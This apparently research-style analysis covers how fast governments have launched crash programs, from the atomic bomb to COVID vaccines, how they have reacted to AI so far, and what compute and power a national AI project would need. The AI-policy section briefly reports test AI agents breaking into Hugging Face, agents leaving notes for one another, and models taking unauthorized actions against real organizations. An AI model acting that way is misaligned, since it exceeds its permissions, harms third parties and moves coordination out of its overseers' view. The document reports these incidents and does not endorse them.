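| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 46 | 0.5 | – | 48 |
| Explorer 1 satellite | 27 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Synthetic rubber | 35 | 1 | At most 29 | 6 |
| Radiation Laboratory | – | 2 | – | – |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Under 1 | 2 | At most 13 | 9 |
| Apollo | 41 | 4 | 35 | 95 |
| American atomic bomb | 28 | 6 | 27 | 42 |
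| Hydrogen bomb | 59 | 6 | – | 32 |
| British radar | 5 | 10 | At most 52 | 26 |
| Armored trucks (MRAP) | 18 | 23 | 13 | 3 |
| Strategic Computing | – | 24 | – | – |
| Anthrax vaccine | – | 33 | – | Never |
| Soviet Moon landing | – | 39 | – | Never |
| Synthetic fuels | – | 80 | – | 48 |
| German atomic bomb | No trigger | No program | – | – |
| **Median** | **28** | **6** | **28** | **29** |
| **Range** | **0–59** | **0.5–80** | **13–52** | **3–95** |

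Each case had to have a specific technical or industrial goal and, except for Germany, a shock with a date. That excludes general agencies such as ARPA and NASA, though adding them (at 4 and 12 months) would leave the median launch lag at six months. Britain's COVID-19 vaccine effort is also missing, but adding it (at about 3 months) would not change the median either. Britain's wartime work on the atomic bomb is not a separate case because it became part of the American program.

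Wartime penicillin is missing for a different reason. Gross and Sampat describe how American officials persuaded reluctant drug companies to develop production methods, mostly with the companies' own money, so it is hard to say when a funded government program began. It is also hard to date full scale, or three quarters of peak output, because monthly output was still climbing in the available figures, from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

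The six cases with a full-scale date took a median of about 35 months to reach full scale after the trigger, and 63 months after the warning. The median time to a first result is 29 months, but this covers only programs that had one. It rises to 37 months if the anthrax vaccine and the Soviet Moon landing are counted as taking longer than all the others.

### How far the dates can move

Several triggers are debatable. The earliest defensible choices include General Abizaid's alarm for the armored trucks, Einstein's letter for the American bomb, the fall of France for rubber, and Sputnik for Apollo. The latest include the official MAUD report for the American bomb and the Iranian Revolution for synthetic fuels. The table below shows the medians recalculated with the earliest triggers, with the latest, and with other changes made one at a time.

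| Test | Warning to trigger | Launch lag | Scale-up lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main coding | 28 | 6 | 28 |
| Earliest defensible triggers | 7 | 22 | 28 |
| Latest defensible triggers | 31 | 5 | 28 |
| Later dates for the funded program | 28 | 12 | 26 |
| Full scale set at half of peak | 28 | 6 | At most 23 |
| Any one case left out | 28–32 | 6 | 27–29 |

The claim that governments typically respond within six months depends partly on how the trigger is dated, because the median launch lag can range from 5 to 22 months depending on that choice. The median also doubles, to 12 months, if a program counts as launched only once it had substantial funding, for example at the Army's construction plan for the atomic bomb or the announcement of Operation Warp Speed.

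Changing the trigger date only shifts months between the first two columns. It doesn't affect the time from warning to funded program, which has a median of 36 months across the nine cases where both of those dates are known. Three years is therefore a safer estimate than six months of how long governments take to act on a danger they have heard about, though it still depends on which warning is chosen.

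The scale-up lag varies much less, staying between 23 and 29 months in every test. It could be slightly longer, because sources disagree about when the Manhattan Project's funding peaked. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the peak in 1946, whereas Brookings puts it in 1944. The monthly figures support Brookings, because spending in July 1945 was less than half its August 1944 level. Even if the project did not reach full scale until July 1945, the median scale-up lag would be 32 months.

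The median launch lag of six months is less certain than it appears when one program is left out at a time. It doesn't change in that test because the two middle programs, the American atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, both took six months. Leaving out the four programs launched between 1940 and 1945 raises it to between 16 and 17 months. The fourteen programs are not a random sample, but if they were, a standard 94 percent confidence interval for the median would run from 2 to 24 months.

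### Whether a program follows, and when

A launch lag exists only if a program does. The chance that a shock has produced a program by time *t* is

P(program by *t*) = *p* × F(*t*)

where *p* is the share of shocks that ever produce a program and F(*t*) is the share of those programs that have started by time *t*. The pooled table gives a rough F. Eight of the fourteen programs started within six months, nine within a year and eleven within two years. The next table shows what this implies for three values of *p*, chosen only as illustrations.

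| Months since the trigger | F(*t*) | Chance if *p* = 100% | Chance if *p* = 50% | Chance if *p* = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 of 14 | 57% | 29% | 6% |
| 12 | 9 of 14 | 64% | 32% | 6% |
| 24 | 11 of 14 | 79% | 39% | 8% |
| 60 | 13 of 14 | 93% | 46% | 9% |

The unknown *p* affects the chance of a program more than the launch lags do. Extending the window from six months to five years raises that chance by a little over half, while raising *p* from 10 percent to 100 percent raises it tenfold. Even a modest share of shocks without programs lengthens the typical wait. If 30 percent of shocks never produce a program, half of all shocks have produced one only when F reaches 71 percent, since 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5. In the pooled table, this increases the wait from six months to 23.

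Fourteen of the fifteen cases led to a program, but this does not show that *p* is 93 percent, because most of the cases are included because a program existed for someone to write about. Germany, the only case without a program, has no trigger, so it does not strictly belong in the count. The trigger rule also requires alarmed leaders, so *p* measured from triggers leaves out every danger that leaders dismissed. *p* would be lower if measured from warnings.

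It is also hard to know when to conclude that a shock will not produce a program. Someone who compiled the table at the end of 1979 would have listed the oil embargo as having produced no synthetic fuel program in 74 months. The program came six months later. Statisticians call a case censored when observation ends before the event has happened, whether or not it would have happened later. The German case is censored by the country's defeat in May 1945, about six years after scientists first wrote to the War Office.

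Dropping censored cases makes a program look too likely, and counting them as permanent failures makes it look too unlikely. Suppose that programs follow three of five shocks, after 2, 6 and 30 months, and that the other two still have no program when observation ends, after 12 and 60 months. Dropping those two would suggest that a program always comes within 30 months, while counting them as permanent failures would put the chance of a program at 60 percent.

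The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each case only while it is under observation. At 2 months, a program launches in one of the five cases, leaving 80 percent without one. At 6 months, a program launches in one of the remaining four, leaving 60 percent. One case was last observed at 12 months, so only two are still under observation at month 30. A program then launches in one of those two, which halves the share without a program to 30 percent. The estimated chance of a program within 30 months is therefore 70 percent. This assumes that the case last observed at 12 months had the same prospects as the cases observed for longer.

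The method can estimate *p* only if observers follow many cases long enough for launches to stop. It also needs a full list of shocks, chosen before anyone looks at the response. A researcher might list every cut in the supply of a strategic material, or every new weapon tested by a rival, that a few governments faced over fifty years. Even then, if 10 of 20 such shocks led to programs, the 95 percent confidence interval for *p* would run from about 27 to 73 percent.

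Calls for crash programs are easier to collect than shocks, but they are a poor substitute because few of them follow an event that alarmed people who control budgets. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, used news alerts to show that someone calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes including cancer, AIDS and solar power. Dividing the number of crash programs by the number of such calls would give a *p* close to zero.

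### War, earlier work, money and science

The earlier cases suggest several reasons why some governments move faster than others. Splitting the fourteen launch lags into two groups allows a crude test of four of these reasons.

| Condition when the program began | Median launch lag if yes (months) | Median launch lag if no (months) | Cases in the smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It served a war the country was already fighting | 6 | 6 | American atomic bomb, rubber, armored trucks |
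| The government already had a program in the same field | 4 | 33 | British radar, anthrax vaccine, synthetic fuels |
| The executive could start it without a new law or a vote of money | 6 | 33 | Apollo, anthrax vaccine, synthetic fuels |
| The basic science was known | 4 | 6 | American atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb, Strategic Computing |

War makes no difference in this coding, but swapping one case changes that result. The armored trucks count as a wartime program, although the Iraq war did not involve the whole economy as the Second World War did. If the Soviet bomb, which Stalin ordered in August 1945, replaces them in the war group, the median is 1 month for that group and 10 for the rest. Total war may well speed up launches, but the smaller war in Iraq clearly didn't guarantee a fast one.

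An earlier program and ready money look much more important, but their effects can't be separated using this table because the anthrax vaccine and synthetic fuels are in the slow group in both comparisons and account for nearly all of the difference. Three of the fourteen lags chosen at random would have a median of 33 months or more about 9 percent of the time, so a result like that should appear fairly often by chance when four comparisons are made.

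Some of the coding is also debatable. The Interior Department already had an office for coal research before the oil embargo, so synthetic fuels arguably had an earlier program. Reclassifying that case narrows the gap from 4 versus 33 months to 5 versus about 22. COVID-19 vaccines could also be reclassified if the emergency money Congress voted in March 2020 counts as a new law. That would lower the median for programs that needed Congress from 33 months to between 18 and 19.

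The detailed histories are better evidence than the medians that ready money helps. In particular, the Radiation Laboratory started before its final contract, while the anthrax fund spent a year and a half in Congress. Apollo got its vote within four months, but its agency already existed.

Unknown science hardly affects the launch lag, probably because officials can approve a program without knowing how to finish it. It has more effect on the time to a first result. Programs based on known science took a median of about 18 months to produce one, whereas the atomic and hydrogen bombs took 42 and 32 months and Strategic Computing missed its main goals. Engineering alone can take even longer, as it did for Apollo.

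The Congressional Research Service uses different criteria to explain why the Manhattan Project and Apollo did better than federal energy research: the threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer. The government wanted one bomb design that worked and one safe trip to the Moon, and it was the customer for both. Energy research had to satisfy private buyers, protect the environment and support several technologies at once. Funding differed less than one might expect. Energy research at its height, from 1975 to 1980, averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo. The three criteria fit synthetic fuels well but do not explain the anthrax vaccine, which failed despite having a clear goal and a government buyer.

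### What fifteen cases can show

Eleven of the fifteen cases are American, and many of the fifteen led to others. The American atomic bomb led to the Soviet one, which led to the hydrogen bomb. Kennedy's speech eventually led to the Soviet Moon program, and British radar research supplied the magnetron for the Radiation Laboratory. Vannevar Bush and James Conant were involved in several of the wartime programs. The fifteen cases therefore provide much less information than fifteen independent cases would, and hardly any about governments outside the United States.

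The cases are useful for disproving general claims. Stalin launched a program within weeks, so it is false that governments can never move that fast. Project Independence showed that funding does not always follow soon after a quick announcement.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often things happen. None of the six dated scale-ups took less than a year, but even if a third of all crash programs did, a sample of six would include none of them about 9 percent of the time. Gross and Sampat also warn against generalizing from the Second World War, the source of the wartime cases with the shortest launch lags.

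The four programs that failed took 24 to 80 months to launch, while the ten that worked took 23 months or less. This may be because alarm fades and late programs lose support, but it may also reflect how the cases were chosen and dated. Some of the failures are in the table because their slowness made them instructive. If the lags for Strategic Computing and synthetic fuels were measured from later triggers, both would be shorter than the 23 months for the armored trucks, which worked. We would need a list of failures chosen without regard to speed to settle the matter.

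### How often the government controls an innovation

A better-known base rate measures how often the US government controls important innovations, rather than how long governments take to respond to a shock. Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important innovations from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. A later analysis of his list, meant to help forecast who will control the first AGI, classes 7.7 of 27.5 innovations (28 percent) as controlled by the US government, counting shared projects as fractions. Control means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology.

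In the analysis, governments controlled 35 percent of cases during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19 percent at other times. For projects that would cost over a billion dollars at the scale of today's economy, the share is 38 percent, against 24 percent for cheaper ones. Giving extra weight to expensive cases raises the overall figure to 31 percent. The groups are small, though. The 38 percent is three cases out of eight, so recoding one of the other five as government-controlled would raise it to 50 percent. The war category also covers nearly everything from 1914 to 1991, which makes it hard to separate the effect of war from other changes over the century.

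One critic objected that the analysis labels the airplane and the decoding of the human genome as having no government control, although the big aircraft makers worked for the government in the Second World War and the government started, directed and largely paid for the genome project. The reply was that most of the labels come from Anderson-Samways, who looked at the people who made the first version of a technology, such as the Wright brothers. The critic answered that by this standard AI could never count as government-controlled, because the inventors of neural networks worked with little government involvement.

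The critic is right that the choice of stage matters. Classifying both the airplane and the genome as fully government-controlled would raise the share only from 28 to 35 percent, but judging every case at a later stage could change many labels. The analysis acknowledges that its list dates inventions inconsistently and omits obvious candidates such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It also finds that contractors completed only 22 percent of the government-controlled innovations, but that figure is partly the result of counting everyone on the Manhattan Project as a government employee, even though DuPont, a private company, built the plutonium plants.

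Even with better coding, the 28 percent would not be an estimate of *p*, because its denominator is successful innovations. Estimating *p* requires a list of shocks, including those that led nowhere. The synthetic fuel program and VaxGen's anthrax vaccine count as launches on the common clock, but neither would appear on a list of great innovations. If private inventors produced most of the technologies that mattered without any crisis, a government could react to every shock and still control few of them.

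## How quickly governments have reacted to AI so far

Governments have reacted to AI shocks with plans, orders, voluntary agreements and coordinating bodies. In 2026 the White House reacted this way twice in under three months. Two of the responses since 2016 were funded programs, but neither was a crash program. By late November 2026 no government had publicly announced a national AI project, though one could exist in secret, as the Manhattan Project did until Hiroshima.

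### China after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. If the match prompted the plan, the government took 16 months to react.

The link between the two is loose because Chinese officials had other reasons to act. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and the Obama White House published reports on AI that October. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, China's best player, in May 2017. Counting from that match cuts the lag to two months, but officials must have started work on such a broad plan before it.

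China's plan announced targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 but left ministries, local governments and companies to find most of the money. Companies have since built China's leading models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep coming "uncomfortably close to the American frontier." It is hard to say how much the plan contributed to their progress.

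### Britain and the United States after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The government modelled the taskforce on its COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The launch lag was just under five months.

The taskforce's first brief included helping Britain build its own AI capability, but within months it was focusing on testing other developers' models for dangers. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it outlasted a change of government. Nolan reports that in tests in July 2026, the institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by two American models against real people and organizations. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off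 some of their safeguards. The taskforce counts as a funded program if its goal was to give the government its own ability to examine advanced AI, but it was never a program to build AGI.

The United States took longer and spent less. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. On 30 October, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, which officials had used in 2020 to get supplies to vaccine makers.

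President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. A president can issue an order without Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, is harder to undo, but it also took much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have triggered it.

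### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy. The order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* reprints this passage and presents the order as the start of a government push towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

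The Genesis Mission is meant to apply AI to science, with the goal of doubling scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Its central product is a platform that connects researchers with data, computing power and AI tools. A year before the mission launched, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission had urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. That recommendation came with no funding, and Genesis did not carry it out.

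The newer Genesis documents use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, so a grant for "Super Intelligence for science" is a grant for AI in science. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

The order set a series of deadlines for the first nine months.

| Days after the order | Due | Task | Result |
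| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges | 26 challenges published on 12 February |
| 90 | 22 February | Identify available federal computing resources | Internal task |
| 120 | 24 March | Choose first datasets and models, and plan for more | Hundreds of datasets prepared by November |
| 240 | 22 July | Review laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments | Internal task |
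| 270 | 21 August | Try to demonstrate the platform on one challenge | Platform unveiled within the first year |

The department only had to send its list of challenges to the White House by the first deadline, so the list's publication in February does not prove that it was late. The department could have finished the two internal tasks without leaving much public trace. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) already described the platform in July as built by the Energy Department. That suggests the department was on schedule, though a demonstration on one challenge is a modest test.

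Much of the harder work was unfinished after a year. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, said that preparing old datasets for AI still required a huge effort, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Scientific instruments also needed upgrading. One early product was a set of public coding tools, which Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* describes as the first resources from two of the mission's component projects.

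The White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and the first 278 projects on 22 July 2026. More than 15 agencies were to contribute research awards, funding opportunities, data and facilities. By October there were 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software for running particle accelerators.

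Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, such as computing time and access to their models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. FedScoop reports that in late November Congress had still not passed a 2027 budget for the mission. Gil said it was "limited by funding". He also denied reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis, according to Zhang.

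Genesis counts as a funded program because the Energy Department has a mandate, money and projects under way. Its launch lag cannot be measured, since the order cited a general race for technological dominance and no particular event. The department already had laboratories, supercomputers and a research budget, so the program arguably began with the order. The first 278 projects followed in 240 days, which is quick for a grant program and more than the 200 or so contracts that Vannevar Bush's research committee signed in its first year.

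The mission still does not meet the definition of a crash program. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the department received more than 5,000 proposals, so it funded at most about 6 percent of them, and its leaders declined to judge the mission by any single moonshot. Teams compete for small awards and then for larger ones, which limits waste but takes longer. The sums are also far smaller. If agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about a sixteenth of peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo, scaled to the 2020 economy.

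Genesis could also help a later AGI project launch faster. Governments have usually launched faster when they already had an organization in the field, and Genesis gives the Energy Department working relationships with AI companies. But managing hundreds of science grants would give the department's staff little practice in training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

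In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and limited access to a small group of partners. This announcement counts as the trigger because, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms.

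Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the reversal to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, only 12 days later than planned and about two months after the Mythos announcement.

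The main provision of Trump's AI order lets companies give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and companies had wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. It also gives agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It provides no new money. Officials are to look for existing grant programs with funds to spare, and everything is subject to what Congress has already appropriated.

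Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review process. They presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August, three days after the deadline, and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined which models it covered and that it appeared to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

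Critics objected to the arrangement for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the public could not rely on rules that only companies had seen. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, thought the arrangement amounted to licensing in secret. Both complaints are hard to judge without the text. Formally, though, a company can decline to take part, so the June order created a coordination body and a voluntary procedure but no binding rule.

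### The Hugging Face attack and the autumn measures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's researchers later traced the behavior to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had breached other companies' systems during tests.

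On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire outside evaluators and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard notes that the accord is not a law and does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor. Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

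Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. In the announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), he gave it the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its charter includes looking for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. The force has no announced budget for building anything.

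The task force may yet lead to a rule. In October Clayton said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose purpose National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as coordinating the department's investigations and cases.

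The accord and the force each took about eleven weeks, counting from the disclosure of 16 July. Their trigger is less certain than the June order's, because several companies disclosed similar incidents over the summer. If a later disclosure was the trigger, the lag was shorter.

### How the responses compare with earlier programs

| Response | Event before it | Lag in months | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
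| China's AI plan, July 2017 | AlphaGo's victory | 16 | Announcement |
| British taskforce, April 2023 | ChatGPT | 5 | Funded program |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | ChatGPT | 11 | Rule |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | No single event | – | Funded program |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 2 | Coordination body and voluntary review |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Hugging Face attack | 2.5 | Announcement |
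| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Under 3 | Coordination body |

None of the seven government reactions is a crash program. The six with a trigger took a median of about four months, close to the three months that the four publicly announced historical programs took to be announced. Only the British taskforce can be compared at the next stage, a funded program. It took five months, close to the historical median of six, but it needed a small team and some computing power rather than factories.

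The American responses of 2026 were much quicker than the response to ChatGPT. But none of them needed thousands of staff or billions from Congress, so these lags are weak evidence of how fast the same government could launch a national AI project.

By the end of November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, there was still no publicly known AI crash program. Thirteen of the fourteen historical programs had started within four years of their triggers. The absence looks unusual by comparison, but the sample includes only shocks that eventually led to a program, and leaders mostly treated ChatGPT as a reason to write rules. If the trigger was instead Claude Mythos Preview, less than eight months had passed, and six of the fourteen programs took longer than that to start.

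Governments also had less reason to build AI themselves than they had to build an atomic bomb or a chain of radar stations. Private companies were already spending heavily to develop it. The shocks of 2026 came from models that were too good at breaking into computers, and officials who wanted to control those models did not need a crash program to build more of them.

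## What a national AI project would need and how long each part takes

A national AI project would need computing, electricity, staff, security and legal authority. The wartime rubber program had to build its industry almost from nothing, but most of the chips and power for an AI project are already privately owned. The government could rent them, direct their owners or take them over. Protecting them from foreign spies could take longer than any of those options.

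### Epoch AI's estimate

AI developers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, based on the H100 chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, counts one Google chip as about 2.3 H100-equivalents because it does roughly 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100.

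Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing. In July 2025, its writers Berg and Ho (2025) asked in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* how much computing power the United States could gather if it spent the same share of GDP as it had on earlier crash programs. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share would require about $122 billion a year. Matching Apollo's would require about $244 billion a year, counting all of NASA's budget.

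They reached an answer in two ways. One starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. A fifth goes on things other than hardware, and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion FLOP per second per dollar ≈ 1.7e22 FLOP per second

That equals about 17 million H100s. Training with less precise numbers doubles the chips' speed, and Berg and Ho assume the chips reach 40 percent of their top speed in practice. A 100-day training run would then use 1.2e29 FLOP.

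The other method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. It gives 27 million H100-equivalents and, by their calculation, about 3e29 FLOP, though under the assumptions they used for the budget, that many chips would do about 1.9e29. Their headline figure is a run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, 500 times larger than any known in July 2025. The computing used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase would take four and a half years, until around the end of 2029.

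The 27 million chips are the ones American companies were expected to buy anyway. In that version of the estimate, the project gains its two years by using all of them together under one organization, without adding any chips. Berg and Ho think that merging alone, with each run still using the same share of the total, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, which is about one year of growth. The other year has to come from devoting a much larger share of the chips to one run, which would leave few for experiments or for everyday users of AI products.

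They also give reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might both prompt the project and cut off its supply of chips. Developers normally make smaller test runs before a very large one, and extra money can't shorten these much. If each run were ten times larger than the last and took 100 days, with two months between runs to study the results, three runs would take about fourteen months, even if all the chips were ready on the first day.

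### What the 2026 figures change

Private spending has overtaken the budgets that Berg and Ho imagined. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). After the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported a count of their planned investment for 2026 that came to about $725 billion. That is three times the Apollo share and six times the Manhattan share. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, and some goes abroad, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total investment in AI chips and data centers close to $1 trillion a year.

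The estimate of 27 million chips now looks cautious. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the total had tripled within a year. If it triples again in 2026, the world will have about 60 million, and the United States would need less than half of them to reach Berg and Ho's figure a year early. (The newer counts include Google's and other companies' chips, which they left out.)

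Their figure for electricity looks much too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million, or 1,100 watts each. Newer chips need less power for the same computation, but even Meta's Hyperion data center, planned for 2028, would need about 440 watts per H100-equivalent. At those rates 27 million would need between 12 and 30 gigawatts. They seem to have assumed that a chip doing 40 percent of its possible calculations draws 40 percent of its possible power, but real chips draw more than that, which probably explains part of the gap.

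This matters most if the project puts all its chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with 1.04 gigawatts for its computers. The largest planned site would have 2.26 gigawatts in 2028. A single-site run on the scale Berg and Ho describe therefore looks infeasible by the end of 2027. But they chose one site as the worst case, and developers can spread a run over several. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027, so private companies may already be arranging enough power for a project that used many sites.

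| | Berg and Ho, July 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly spending | $122–244 billion | About $725 billion planned by four companies |
| H100-equivalents | 27 million in the United States by late 2027 | About 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 |
| Power for 27 million | 7.4 gigawatts | 12–30 gigawatts |
| Power at one site | 7.4 gigawatts | 1.0 now, 2.3 planned for 2028 |

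### Building more

In a separate 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing investment adds about a year to lead times, though it also mentions eight months. Lead times grow because larger buyers depend on slower suppliers. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months. Hundreds of thousands usually require a new data center, which takes one to two years to build. At $10–30 billion, the buyer may also need a power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, the world needs new chip factories, which take four to five years each. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend would put around 2030 would be delayed until about 2035.

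That slowdown had not appeared by 2026. The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 its analysts expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, and they now expect it in 2028. The argument for a slowdown assumed that investors would wait to see returns on one expansion before paying for the next, but so far they have mostly not waited. Chip factories and power plants still have long lead times, but companies that order early and build several sites at once can keep those lead times from slowing growth for a while.

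GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the giant data centers that Epoch AI tracks. The best-known exception is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 122 days. Its successor, Colossus 2, had no working chips in February 2025, about 280,000 H100-equivalents in October and 560,000 by April 2026.

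Analysts disagree about how often data center projects run late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that shortages of power and equipment, along with local opposition, would delay 30 to 50 percent of the projects due in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that almost all of these were speculative projects where construction had not started. That is probably true of many, but not of all. A 1.4-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026. Satellite images from April, described in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* (2026), show six cleared plots and signs of building on only one. The companies deny any delay.

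Electricity is the slowest part of a new site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the security company Gladstone AI, quotes energy specialists who said a large new gas plant takes five to seven years, but could take just over two if the government removed the obstacles to permits and supplies. In December 2024, Energy Department officials told Harris and Harris that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt in one place within the next couple of years. People installing gas turbines thought three to five gigawatts was possible. Almost two years later, the largest site was at 1.04 gigawatts, so the officials were nearly right, although no crash program had tested their forecast.

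The government could use the Defense Production Act to give its own project priority for turbines and transformers. But the project would compete mainly with other AI data centers for this equipment, so it would get much of it by taking it from them, without adding to the national total.

### Taking over what exists

Adding $244 billion, the size of the Apollo program, to investment of $1 trillion a year would raise it by about a quarter. Since the world's AI computing is tripling every year, that increase equals less than three months of growth, even if suppliers could meet the extra demand without raising prices. A state that wants a lead would gain more by controlling existing chips.

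Renting chips is the simplest way to get them, and companies already do it on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. At that price, $244 billion would rent at least 4.9 million H100-equivalents for a year, nearly three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But owners have already promised most of their chips to other customers, so the government would have to outbid those customers or order them to give up their claims.

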